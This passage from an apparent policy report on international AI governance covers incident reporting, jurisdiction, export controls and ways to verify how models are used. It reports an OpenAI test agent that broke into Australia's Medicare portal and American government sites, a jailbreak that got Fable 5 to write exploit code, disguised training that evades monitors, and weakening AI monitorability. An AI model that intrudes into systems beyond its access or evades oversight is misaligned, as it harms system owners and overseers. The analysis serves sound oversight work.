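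The Australian government was also slow to respond. OpenAI sent its email on 10 September to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first looked at it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

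### What the United States knew and could have required

Nobody has published evidence that American officials knew of the Medicare breach before Australia did. They had some general warning of the danger, but only after the breach on 18 June (American time), so the warnings do not show that Washington should have prevented it. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that former officials warned in August of unintended intrusions into government systems by AI agents. The Hugging Face intrusion also became known in the summer. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also collected data from American government websites, though CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) describes that data as publicly available.

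The United States had ample capacity to act, since OpenAI is an American company and Congress could have required it to log its agents' connections, review the logs and report intrusions within days. Existing American law covers the case poorly. Intentionally breaking into a computer is a federal crime, but here the agent apparently chose the method itself. California's SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but those it covers mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach probably fell outside it.

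### What Australia could claim

The known facts do not support attributing the agent's conduct to the United States. OpenAI was testing its own model for its own purposes, and there is no public sign that the US government directed the test or adopted the conduct as its own.

A due diligence claim would be weak on three of its four elements. Australia could show that the United States had capacity, but it has no evidence of actual knowledge. It would have to argue that the United States, as home to the leading AI companies, should have known that test agents might break into foreign systems. The harm was probably too slight to count as significant. As for reasonable measures, Australia could argue that the United States should have had a reporting rule. That rule would have revealed the breach sooner but not prevented it, so Australia could recover at most the losses caused by the delay.

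Even if Australia had a good claim against the United States, the ICJ could not hear it unless a treaty gave the Court jurisdiction or Washington consented, because the United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986. Australia could still ask for American help with evidence, since both states are parties to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and for assurances that it would be told sooner next time. Albanese took his complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and there is no public record of any claim against the United States.

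Australia has turned to its own law instead. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that one was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, and another was to explore a criminal offence for a company whose model does harm that the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent". That wording closely resembles the due diligence standard for states, but applies directly to companies. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. How far Australia could enforce it against a California-based company is a question of jurisdiction.

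Several facts that would decide a legal claim remain unknown:

- when, and from whom, the US government first learned of the breach;
- which country the agent's computers were in, and who owned them;
- what limits OpenAI had placed on the agent's internet access;
- what the Australian review found, since the government released only its recommendations.

### Carrying out the duty through cloud companies

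A state that accepts a due diligence duty must still decide where to apply it. *From Compute to Coercion* (Luo, 2026) proposes the companies that rent out computing power, because they can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. Luo is concerned with "grey-zone" harm, such as influence campaigns and cyber operations, which can add up to pressure on another state without any single act clearly breaking international law. Domestic liability usually comes after the damage, and a victim can often use international law only when it can attribute serious conduct to a state.

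Luo places the duty under international law on the state, which carries it out by regulating cloud companies. How much the state requires of a provider would depend on the severity and likelihood of harm, what is known about the risk, the means reasonably available, and the provider's control over the infrastructure and leverage over the customer. The state could require providers to check identities, preserve records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend particular customers.

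This proposal would have done little to prevent the Medicare breach. OpenAI would pass any identity check, and a company that rents out computers has no obvious reason to examine a well-known customer's tests. Preserved records would have helped investigators afterwards. The proposal is more useful against an unknown customer who rents chips to run a downloaded model, though it does not cover someone who owns the chips. A state might also use its duty as an excuse to monitor everyone's computing, so Luo wants the rules to be proportionate and the reporting limited to defined activities.

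### Paying for harm

Even a careful state may have companies that cause damage. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that debate about AI liability has stayed mainly within national legal systems, although AI supply chains cross borders. A victim abroad may not know which country's law applies, and compensation standards differ widely. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked the mayor to a bribery scandal. The case did not go ahead.

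Tran considers the treaties on nuclear accidents as a possible model. They generally make the plant's operator liable without proof of fault and require insurance, and public money may cover part of what private insurance cannot. Tran doubts that the model would fit AI well, because taxpayers would be underwriting private companies whose products do not clearly serve the public the way vaccines or energy do. A levy on AI companies would avoid most of that objection.

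### A sample article

The article below uses the technical body from the MIRI draft and the five-day deadline proposed earlier for deployers.

> 1. A party is responsible for any AI system that its own bodies run or direct, even if the system exceeds its instructions.
> 2. Each party must require by law that any company under its jurisdiction whose agents generate more than 10 billion tokens in any 30 days, including in tests and internal use:
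>    (a) records every outside system that its agents enter or try to enter, and keeps the records for a year;
>    (b) reviews the records at least every 30 days; and
>    (c) tells the national authority about any unauthorised entry within five days of when it found the entry or a proper review would have found it.
> 3. Each party must require compute providers in its territory to confirm the identity of anyone renting more than 16 H100-equivalents, to preserve records when the authority asks, and to suspend a customer whose system is causing serious harm.
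> 4. Each party must give its authority the staff and powers to inspect these companies, stop an agent and impose fines. It must publish each year how often the authority used each power.
> 5. A party that learns from any source that an AI system under its jurisdiction has entered a computer system in another state without permission must tell that state's contact point within 48 hours and take all reasonable steps to stop the harm. Each party must staff its contact point at all hours.
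> 6. If such a system causes harm in another state, the company must pay for it. A party must also pay for harm that results from its own breach of this article, and the party must prove that it complied. A fund, financed by a levy on the companies in paragraph 2, must cover any harm that nobody else pays for.
> 7. A panel drawn from the Technical Body's list must decide disputes under this article, and its decisions bind the parties.
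> 8. This article does not reduce any duty under general international law.

Paragraph 2 covers internal tests because the Medicare agent was in one, so a rule limited to released products would have missed it. Paragraph 5 requires a party to warn the other state however small the harm. Paragraph 8 stops a government from arguing that the article replaced a broader customary duty.

| Question | General standard | Sample article |
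|---|---|---|
| Does a duty exist for computer networks? | States disagree | Yes, between the parties |
| Must the state know of the danger? | It must know, or should have known | The state must make companies look and report |
| How serious must the harm be? | At least significant | Any unauthorised entry triggers a warning |
| Who has to prove the state's conduct? | Mainly the injured state, with some help from inference | The state accused of neglect |
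| Who decides? | Often nobody | A panel whose decisions bind |

If the United States and Australia had been parties, OpenAI's review would have been due by 19 July, its report by 24 July and the warning to Australia by 26 July, 46 days before the email arrived. Even if a proper review could not have found the breach and OpenAI had still discovered it on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 19 August. The warning would also have gone to someone on duty.

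Searching the records would cost money. OpenAI said publicly that it was spending over $500,000 a day on its review of past activity, using around 7,000 chips, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Much of that work is a backlog, because the review goes back to November 2025. Companies that had to search their logs every month would have a reason to make them easy to search.

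A harder problem is persuading the United States, which rejects the general duty, to accept a specific one with a binding panel. Negotiators are most likely to drop paragraph 7, but the remaining duties would still be worth having, and Washington might accept them. OpenAI's disclosures in September showed that an American company's agents also get into American government websites, and the next intrusion may come from a company abroad. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, and Anthropic said it would welcome it, so the two companies with the most to report are unlikely to lead the opposition.

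## Deciding which state governs an inference service used across borders

The sample article above makes each state police the companies "under its jurisdiction", but several states can claim the same service. Suppose a user in Brazil pays an American company to use a model running on the company's servers in Japan. The user tells an agent to steal patient records from a hospital in Portugal, and the agent succeeds. Each of the four states can apply its law to part of this case. Unless a treaty settles which of them acts first, the company may receive contradictory orders, or every government may wait for another to act. The most workable rule gives the lead to the company's home state and lets the others step in if the home state does nothing.

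### Territory, nationality and effects

International law separates the power to make a rule about an event from the power to enforce it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice found that Turkey could prosecute the French officer on watch when a French steamer hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. It found this partly because the deaths occurred on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory. But the Court also held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Portugal can make it a crime to steal from a Portuguese hospital, wherever the thief is, but it would need permission to send officers to Brazil to make an arrest or to Japan to switch off a server.

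States usually justify applying their law on one of three bases.

| Basis | What it depends on | States it picks in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Where the conduct takes place | Brazil for the request, Japan for the computation, Portugal for the break-in |
| Nationality | A person's citizenship, or the country where a company is incorporated | The United States for the company; Brazil for the user, if the user is Brazilian |
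| Effects | Where the conduct causes substantial harm | Portugal |

The effects of an act are the most disputed basis for jurisdiction. American courts developed this basis in competition cases such as *Alcoa* (1945), which applied American law to agreements among foreign companies that were meant to affect American imports and did affect them. Other governments objected, and in 1980 the United Kingdom passed a law to obstruct such claims. Portugal does not need to rely on effects, because the agent broke into a computer on Portuguese soil. Effects would matter more to Spain if a Spanish company owned the hospital and lost money.

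General international law does not rank these claims, so Portugal could order the company to keep its records of the agent's actions as evidence while another state ordered it to delete them to protect the user's privacy.

### The EU's rule on output

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act combines several of these bases. The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". According to the preamble, which refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", this second rule is meant to prevent circumvention. Without it, a French employer could avoid the Act by paying a firm in India to rank job applicants with a system the employer could not lawfully use in France.

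The hospital theft is harder to classify. The agent's commands are output, and the agent used them on a computer in Portugal, as the user intended. But the company probably did not know where the target was, and it is unsettled whether one customer's intention is enough to bring the company under the Act.

The output rule also covers AI systems but not general-purpose models themselves. The duties to test a model and report incidents apply when a company puts the model on the EU market. If the American company had no European customers, Portugal might be able to apply the Act to it but have few useful duties to enforce, because the rules for systems concern matters such as hiring and banned practices. A drafter who copies the output rule should therefore attach it to a duty that suits agents, such as recording what they do.

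### How the United States shut off two models

The United States based its most dramatic intervention so far on the user's nationality. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded public model mentioned earlier, alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted organisations doing defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

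After the US government learned of the Amazon report, Anthropic received a directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

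The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the technique was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow. In its tests, many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could withdraw. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but the government published no evidence against them.

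On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a second letter. It allowed listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to test future models.

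Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. As a result, no court decided whether the directive was lawful, and Commerce could use the same legal theory again.

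### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreigner in the world. Its two legal grounds were a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

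Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, suggests three things the company might be exporting when it answers a prompt: the weights, the act of inference and the capability itself. The weights fit export law best because they are a file that someone can copy. In the opening example, the American company exported them when it installed the model in Japan. The Brazilian user never received them, so a control on weights would affect the company's foreign staff and its choice of data centre but not its customers.

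To restrict customers, the Commerce Department has to treat access to the model as an export. Under the American "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security regulation *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange such information in speech or writing.

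A user who sends a prompt sees the answer but not the model's weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat the exchange as a release of the model. It adds that in 2016 the Bureau distinguished potential access to technology from a release, because potential access reveals nothing.

The Bureau's earlier view of cloud computing also counts against the directive. In 2009 it decided that selling computing capacity over a network is a service outside the export rules. BIS (2014) then considered customers who use cloud software without downloading it. DeButts (2014), an export lawyer, concluded from these opinions that companies did not need export authorisation to sell such services abroad, as long as they did not export controlled software or technology in the process. Mayer Brown notes that industry has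 relied widely on the opinions and that they were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026.

Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could distil the model from its answers, so access may eventually transfer much of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can reconstruct the source code from it. The distillation argument is much stronger for a customer who collects billions of tokens than for someone who asks one question. It could justify checks on bulk customers, such as those proposed earlier for anyone who generates more than 10 billion tokens in 30 days, but hardly a ban on every foreign user.

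Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that individual answers could count as technology. For example, working instructions for a controlled attack tool might qualify, whether a person or a model wrote them. This approach would suit a treaty better because it concerns what crosses the border. But Commerce named the models in its directive and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

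### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had already started to give Commerce clearer powers, mainly because Chinese companies that cannot buy the most advanced AI chips can rent them in data centres abroad. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China may be renting about 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase its access to advanced computing by about 60%.

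The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) gives the text. It would let Commerce control "remote access", which has four elements:

- a foreign person gains access to an item that is under American export jurisdiction;
- the access is through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service;
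- the person is somewhere other than where the item is;
- the Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

The access may be deliberate, reckless or negligent. During the debate, one of the bill's cosponsors said it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The Senate's version has such a limit, but the House text does not.

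| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Items covered | Anything under American export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services covered | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure only |
| Brazilian user's request | Covered, if the model is a controlled item and the Secretary finds a serious risk | Not covered |

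IAPS thinks the Senate's version is too narrow, since a Chinese company could train a model on a managed platform instead of renting the bare machines. It thinks the House version is broad enough to cover access to AI models. If Congress wants to cover such access, IAPS recommends that it also set out what Commerce may and may not control. The House bill weakens the legal case for the June directive, because the House would probably not have needed to create a power that Commerce already had. The directive's defenders could answer that legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt.

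The remote access bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. An earlier version stalled in the Senate. At the end of July the current version was still waiting for a Senate vote, and Freshfields thought Congress might add it to the annual defence bill (*Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). By mid-October the defence bill had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the remote access bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

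Neither version depends on where the harm occurs. An American citizen who used the same service to rob the Portuguese hospital would not be a foreign person, so the bill would not apply.

### Four rules a treaty could use

**The provider's home state.** Under this rule the United States would deal with the whole case. It has more practical control than any other state because it can fine the company, order it to close the user's account and, under the CLOUD Act of 2018, demand records that the company keeps in Japan.

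But the home state may care little about a hospital in Portugal, and it can cut off foreign users for its own reasons. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, writes that the June shutdown angered Europeans and hurt people who defend computer systems. Ojha writes in *The AI Kill Switch* that France responded at the G7 summit by calling for a "trusted partners" pathway to American models. A company could also move its headquarters to a state with weak rules.

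**The server state.** Japan could inspect the machines or switch them off. This rule is most useful when someone rents servers to run an open-weight model and no company takes responsibility for the service. It works badly for a large provider, which can redirect requests to a data centre in another country within seconds. Japan also has no particular connection to the user or the victim, and states with many data centres would have to do most of the policing.

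**Shared jurisdiction with a priority rule.** All four states would keep their powers, but one would lead. Under the EU's data protection law, the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment leads, the others can object to its draft decisions, and a joint board settles disputes. Ireland's regulator had proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but in 2023 the board required one, which came to €1.2 billion. The other regulators can also take urgent measures on their own territory for up to three months.

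A board whose decisions bind the members prevents a lenient lead regulator from making the final decision, but the process is slow. The United States and China are unlikely to accept such a board soon.

Under mutual recognition of licences, a provider with an American licence could serve Brazil, Japan and Portugal without applying again. Aviation has a similar system under the Chicago Convention of 1944, in which states recognise one another's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them are at least as strict as the international minimum. States that recognise a certificate can still act to protect their own territory. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States, whose regulator had certified it.

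Licences for AI would need a shared test of danger, which does not exist yet. Hoefer describes two approaches. One restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools. The other restricts any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's defence in June relied on the first. If the United States used the second approach and Japan used the first, the same model could be banned in the United States but legal in Japan.

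The hospital case would go differently under each rule.

| Rule | What happens after the theft | If the leading state is outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Home state | The United States orders the company to close the account and keep its records | Members can only restrict the company's access to their own markets |
| Server state | Japan orders the company to stop, and the company can move the service | Companies can put their servers there to avoid the duties |
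| Shared, with priority | The United States leads, and Portugal can act if it does not | The next state in order takes over |
| Mutual recognition | Portugal reports the breach to the United States, which reviews the licence | There is no licence to recognise, so the company must apply to a member |

### States outside the treaty

A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not joined it. If Brazil had not joined, the American company could still close the account, but Portugal would have to rely on ordinary requests for evidence and prosecution. Brazil's constitution forbids extraditing native-born citizens, so a trial would probably depend on Brazilian prosecutors in any case. If Portugal had not joined, the members would owe it nothing under the treaty. The agreement should extend the duty to warn victims to those in non-member states, because an attacker may target a hospital there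 as practice for attacking one in a member state.

The most serious gap arises when the provider's home state is outside the agreement. Members can still require the provider to comply before it serves their customers, as the EU does. They can also stop their own companies from selling it computing power or processing its payments. These measures work on a provider that wants foreign business, but not on one that earns nothing in member states or has its own government's support. A non-member's military could run the service itself, and no rule about jurisdiction would give members control over it.

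### A sample article

The best arrangement for rival states is for the home state to lead in governing the service and for the others to hold emergency powers. States that trust each other's checks can also recognise each other's licences.

> 1. The lead state for an inference service is the party where the provider has its headquarters. If the provider has its headquarters outside the parties, the lead state is the party where the service earns the most revenue.
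> 2. The lead state must make the provider comply with this agreement. Other parties may recognise its licence instead of requiring their own.
> 3. A party that hosts the servers must ensure that records are preserved within 24 hours of another party's request. It must shut down a service that is causing serious harm if nobody can identify the provider.
> 4. A party that suffers serious harm may ask the lead state to act. If the lead state has not acted within 48 hours, that party may order the provider to block requests from its territory, or requests aimed at computers there, for up to 30 days.
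> 5. A party that withdraws a service from users in other parties must tell those parties at once and give its reasons within five days. It must not make access depend on a user's citizenship, except for persons and organisations on a published list.
> 6. A provider based outside the parties may serve their residents only if it appoints a representative in the lead state who can receive orders. If it refuses, the parties must forbid companies in their territory to sell it computing power or process its payments.
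> 7. The panel that decides disputes over incidents also decides disputes under this article.

Suppose Portugal discovers the theft on a Monday morning and contacts the United States and Japan. Japan has until Tuesday morning to secure the records. If the United States has not acted by Wednesday morning, Portugal can order the American company to block requests aimed at Portuguese computers. The company may not be able to recognise them all. If the agent's scaffold runs on the user's machine, the company sees only text going back and forth, and an attacker can leave the target's name out of it. Closing the account is therefore the better remedy, but only the lead state can order it under this article.

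Paragraph 5 would not have prevented the June shutdown, because the United States could still have withdrawn Fable 5 that evening if it thought the model too dangerous. But it would have had to explain the decision to its partners and base the order on the model or the country of use instead of users' citizenship. Most providers have no record of their users' citizenship. They can estimate a user's country from payment details and internet addresses, although users can disguise both.

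The American government might object that a Chinese military engineer living in Germany would then have the same access as a German nurse. The published list in paragraph 5 partly addresses this objection, because a provider can check customers' names against a list more easily than it can establish everyone's nationality. The list would miss people whom no government has identified, and the customer checks described earlier would catch only those of them who use a great deal of inference or ask for a listed ability.

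## Verifying what models are used for

Even when a lead state gives a company its orders, the other members need to know whether the company obeys them. If a state admits inspectors to a large declared data centre, they could probably already find out whether its chips are running a big training job. Methods for proving which model the chips are running are still being developed, and no method covers someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine.

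### What inspectors would have to establish

| Duty | What inspectors must establish | Main methods | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference only | The chips are not training a model | Power and chip readings, limits on data traffic | Small fine-tunes can pass for inference |
| Approved models only | The model in use is on the agreed list | Rerunning a sample of declared work | Work that nobody declares |
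| No unapproved modification | The parameters match those of the tested version | Comparing parameters or outputs with a registered copy | New scaffolds, which leave the parameters alone |
| No banned task | What people and agents asked the model to do | Provider logs and customer records | Privacy, and jobs split into harmless-looking requests |

Inspectors need to see more with each row of the table. They can't learn what a model wrote from a power meter, but to search for banned tasks they have to read people's requests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sorts the methods by whether they work on the chip, outside it, or through people such as inspectors and whistleblowers.

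### Telling training from inference

Training leaves physical traces, partly because it takes more computation per token than inference. In a large training run, the chips also alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a program that recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds disguising training in new ways and retraining the program to detect it. When someone hiding training could study an earlier version of the program, the retrained version caught 43% to 87% of runs that used a disguise it had not been trained on. The readings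 contain no prompts or model parameters, but the chip's owner controls the software that reports them and could send false ones unless the hardware prevents it.

A sensor outside a chip can help identify what the chip is being used for. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, and their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect mixed ordinary inference with a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the parameters. The classifier caught 48% to 88% of these runs when it had not been trained on that disguise, and at least 98% with an extra rule. The study tested only one chip, and inspectors would need physical access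 to every chip they monitored.

A single power meter for the whole building would be much less trouble. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Within five minutes it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1% of inference loads. The only disguise that worked was extreme variation in the work done in each training step. This hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. Nobody has tried the method on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

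The building meter is useful only for large runs. Cursor's training of Composer 2.5, at about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would occupy 10,000 H100s for about 40 days. A run at the MIRI draft's post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP could use 100 of those chips for 12 days, and that 1% of the site's chips would barely change the meter reading. Kimpson and colleagues assume that small training and fine-tuning jobs are always running in the background, and look only for one dominant job. Catching a small fine-tune would require readings from every chip, which would multiply false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's program wrongly flagged about 3% of work that was not training, which on 10,000 chips would mean about 300 false alarms at a time.

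Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because part of it is inference. A classifier would correctly label the clusters that produced Composer 2's practice attempts as running inference. Their traffic would be a better clue to training, because a file of updated parameters is far larger than any normal exchange of text. Scher and Thiergart favour a cap on the data that can enter or leave a group of, for example, 128 chips, which would allow text through but not the updates that chips exchange in a large distributed run. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

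### Rerunning a sample of declared work

An inspector can check which model produced an answer by giving the same input to a trusted copy of the declared model and comparing the results. *DiFR* (2025) does this with output tokens. The provider and the inspector use the same random seed, which leaves the provider little room to deviate. The method could almost always detect within 300 tokens that a provider had secretly compressed the model to four bits per parameter.

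Comparisons are usually approximate because chips round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition depends on the hardware and software. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two widely used inference programs give identical results, to the last bit, if the inspector knows:

- the type of chip and the versions of the software;
- the model's parameters and number format;
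- how the operator divided the model among chips;
- how many requests the chips processed together.

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it adds one number per step. Cankaya also wrote a simulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia chips, so inspectors might not need the same hardware. The full check covered only a small model, and a few compressed formats gave results that varied between identical runs.

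Rerunning declared work can expose a false declaration, but not work that the operator never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device, so far only a design, that records a fingerprint and a time for everything entering or leaving the data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for all of that traffic. The two sides would also need a computer they both trust for the reruns, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

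Suppose the gateway exists and a share *p* of the traffic is undeclared use. If inspectors draw *n* items at random and check each one, their chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% undeclared use and 300 checks, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Undeclared share | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
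| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of use that is undeclared and hardly at all on the size of the service, so sampling takes little compute. Rerunning 3,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, on a model the size of Kimi K2.5, takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is half an hour of one H100's full capacity, though a real check would take more because inspectors have to recreate the size of each batch. Exact matching matters because if one honest answer in a hundred failed to match, 300 checks would produce about three false accusations.

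Sampling is much better at catching steady cheating than a single short job. If cheating constantly takes up 0.1% of a site's computing time, inspectors who make 300 checks a day have a 95% chance of finding it within ten days. But Wei and colleagues improved their hacking agent with eight hours on a single H100, which is one part in 30,000 of a day's work at a site with 10,000 chips. If inspectors sampled that day's work in proportion to computing time, 3,000 checks would have about a 10% chance of finding the job.

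A matching answer also doesn't show which scaffold sent the request, because the same model gives the same output to the same input whether the request came from Cursor's editor or from a platform for breaking into networks.

### Provider logs and inspectors

Providers already hold much of the evidence about banned tasks. Ansari finds that large providers count the tokens in every request and link requests to an account. But according to documentation Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-detection logs for only 30 days by default, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. Google kept such logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. The one-year records proposed earlier would therefore require providers to change their practice.

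A home regulator can compare these logs with bills and identity documents. A foreign government has to consider that the company may have altered the logs with its home government's help, so it would want samples it can rerun and people it can question. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for many kinds of claim, and they point out that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. If doubt remains, the operator can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. That is a workable threat for enforcing a ban on training, but under rules on use it would also stop the service that the rules were meant to permit.

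### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's taxonomy of September 2026, the fullest survey of these tools, covers six mechanisms for monitoring inference, seven for verifying claims about it and seven for enforcing rules. Ansari rated how close each is to being used, drawing on research papers and the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon. When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more pessimistic rating.

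| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology in commercial use | 15 | Token counts, customer accounts, output filters, rate limits |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Secure hardware that proves which model ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proofs that a stated model gave an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

"In commercial use" is an easy standard to meet. One of the fifteen that meet it is reporting the results of capability tests, and a provider's report on its own tests is neither independent nor tamper-proof.

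Ansari then rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of opponent, combining three levels of ability with four roles: developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a user with little skill, six against a moderately skilled one and three against a user with a state's resources. None is adequate against a state that runs the service itself, and seventeen fail outright against it, mostly because they depend on the provider's own meters, filters and account records. Ansari rates the other three (secure hardware, signed records of an agent's tool calls, and rate limits) as partial protection.

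The ratings are one author's judgement. A second rater checked seven mechanisms chosen at random, agreed exactly on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two raters score 0.74 if near misses count as partial agreement and 0.53 if they count as disagreement. The check covered only readiness, so the finding about states rests on Ansari's assessment alone, though the reasoning behind it is hard to fault.

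### The privacy cost

Sampling inference exposes what a company's customers typed, which may include medical questions, legal advice or a foreign ministry's drafts, whereas sampling a training run exposes the company's own secrets. Ansari considers checking individual requests closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and thinks it is unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's would allow checks as detailed as enforcement requires.

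Verification methods that avoid reading users' text may still reveal it. Ansari lists logging which parts of a model each token activates as a way to sort requests by type, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from the same kind of record. They also cite attacks that recovered the design and parameters of models from physical signals. A government that lets a rival's probes into its data centres would risk such leaks, so inspectors' sensors should record no more detail than the check requires.

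Secure hardware could reduce the conflict by checking a request without showing it to anyone, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the versions for AI chips do not yet support work spread over several chips, which the strongest models need. Mathematical proofs could hide both the request and the model, but Ansari estimates that their overhead is orders of magnitude too high for a commercial service. Until one of these methods is ready, inspectors could intrude less by drawing few samples, excluding customers such as hospitals, and letting a home regulator read the text while foreign inspectors see only whether the rerun matched. Relying on a home regulator would bring back some of the trust problem that the reruns were meant to solve.

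### Reasoning that leaves no text

Logs are also becoming less informative about what agents are doing. AI companies commonly use one model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties this monitoring relies on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

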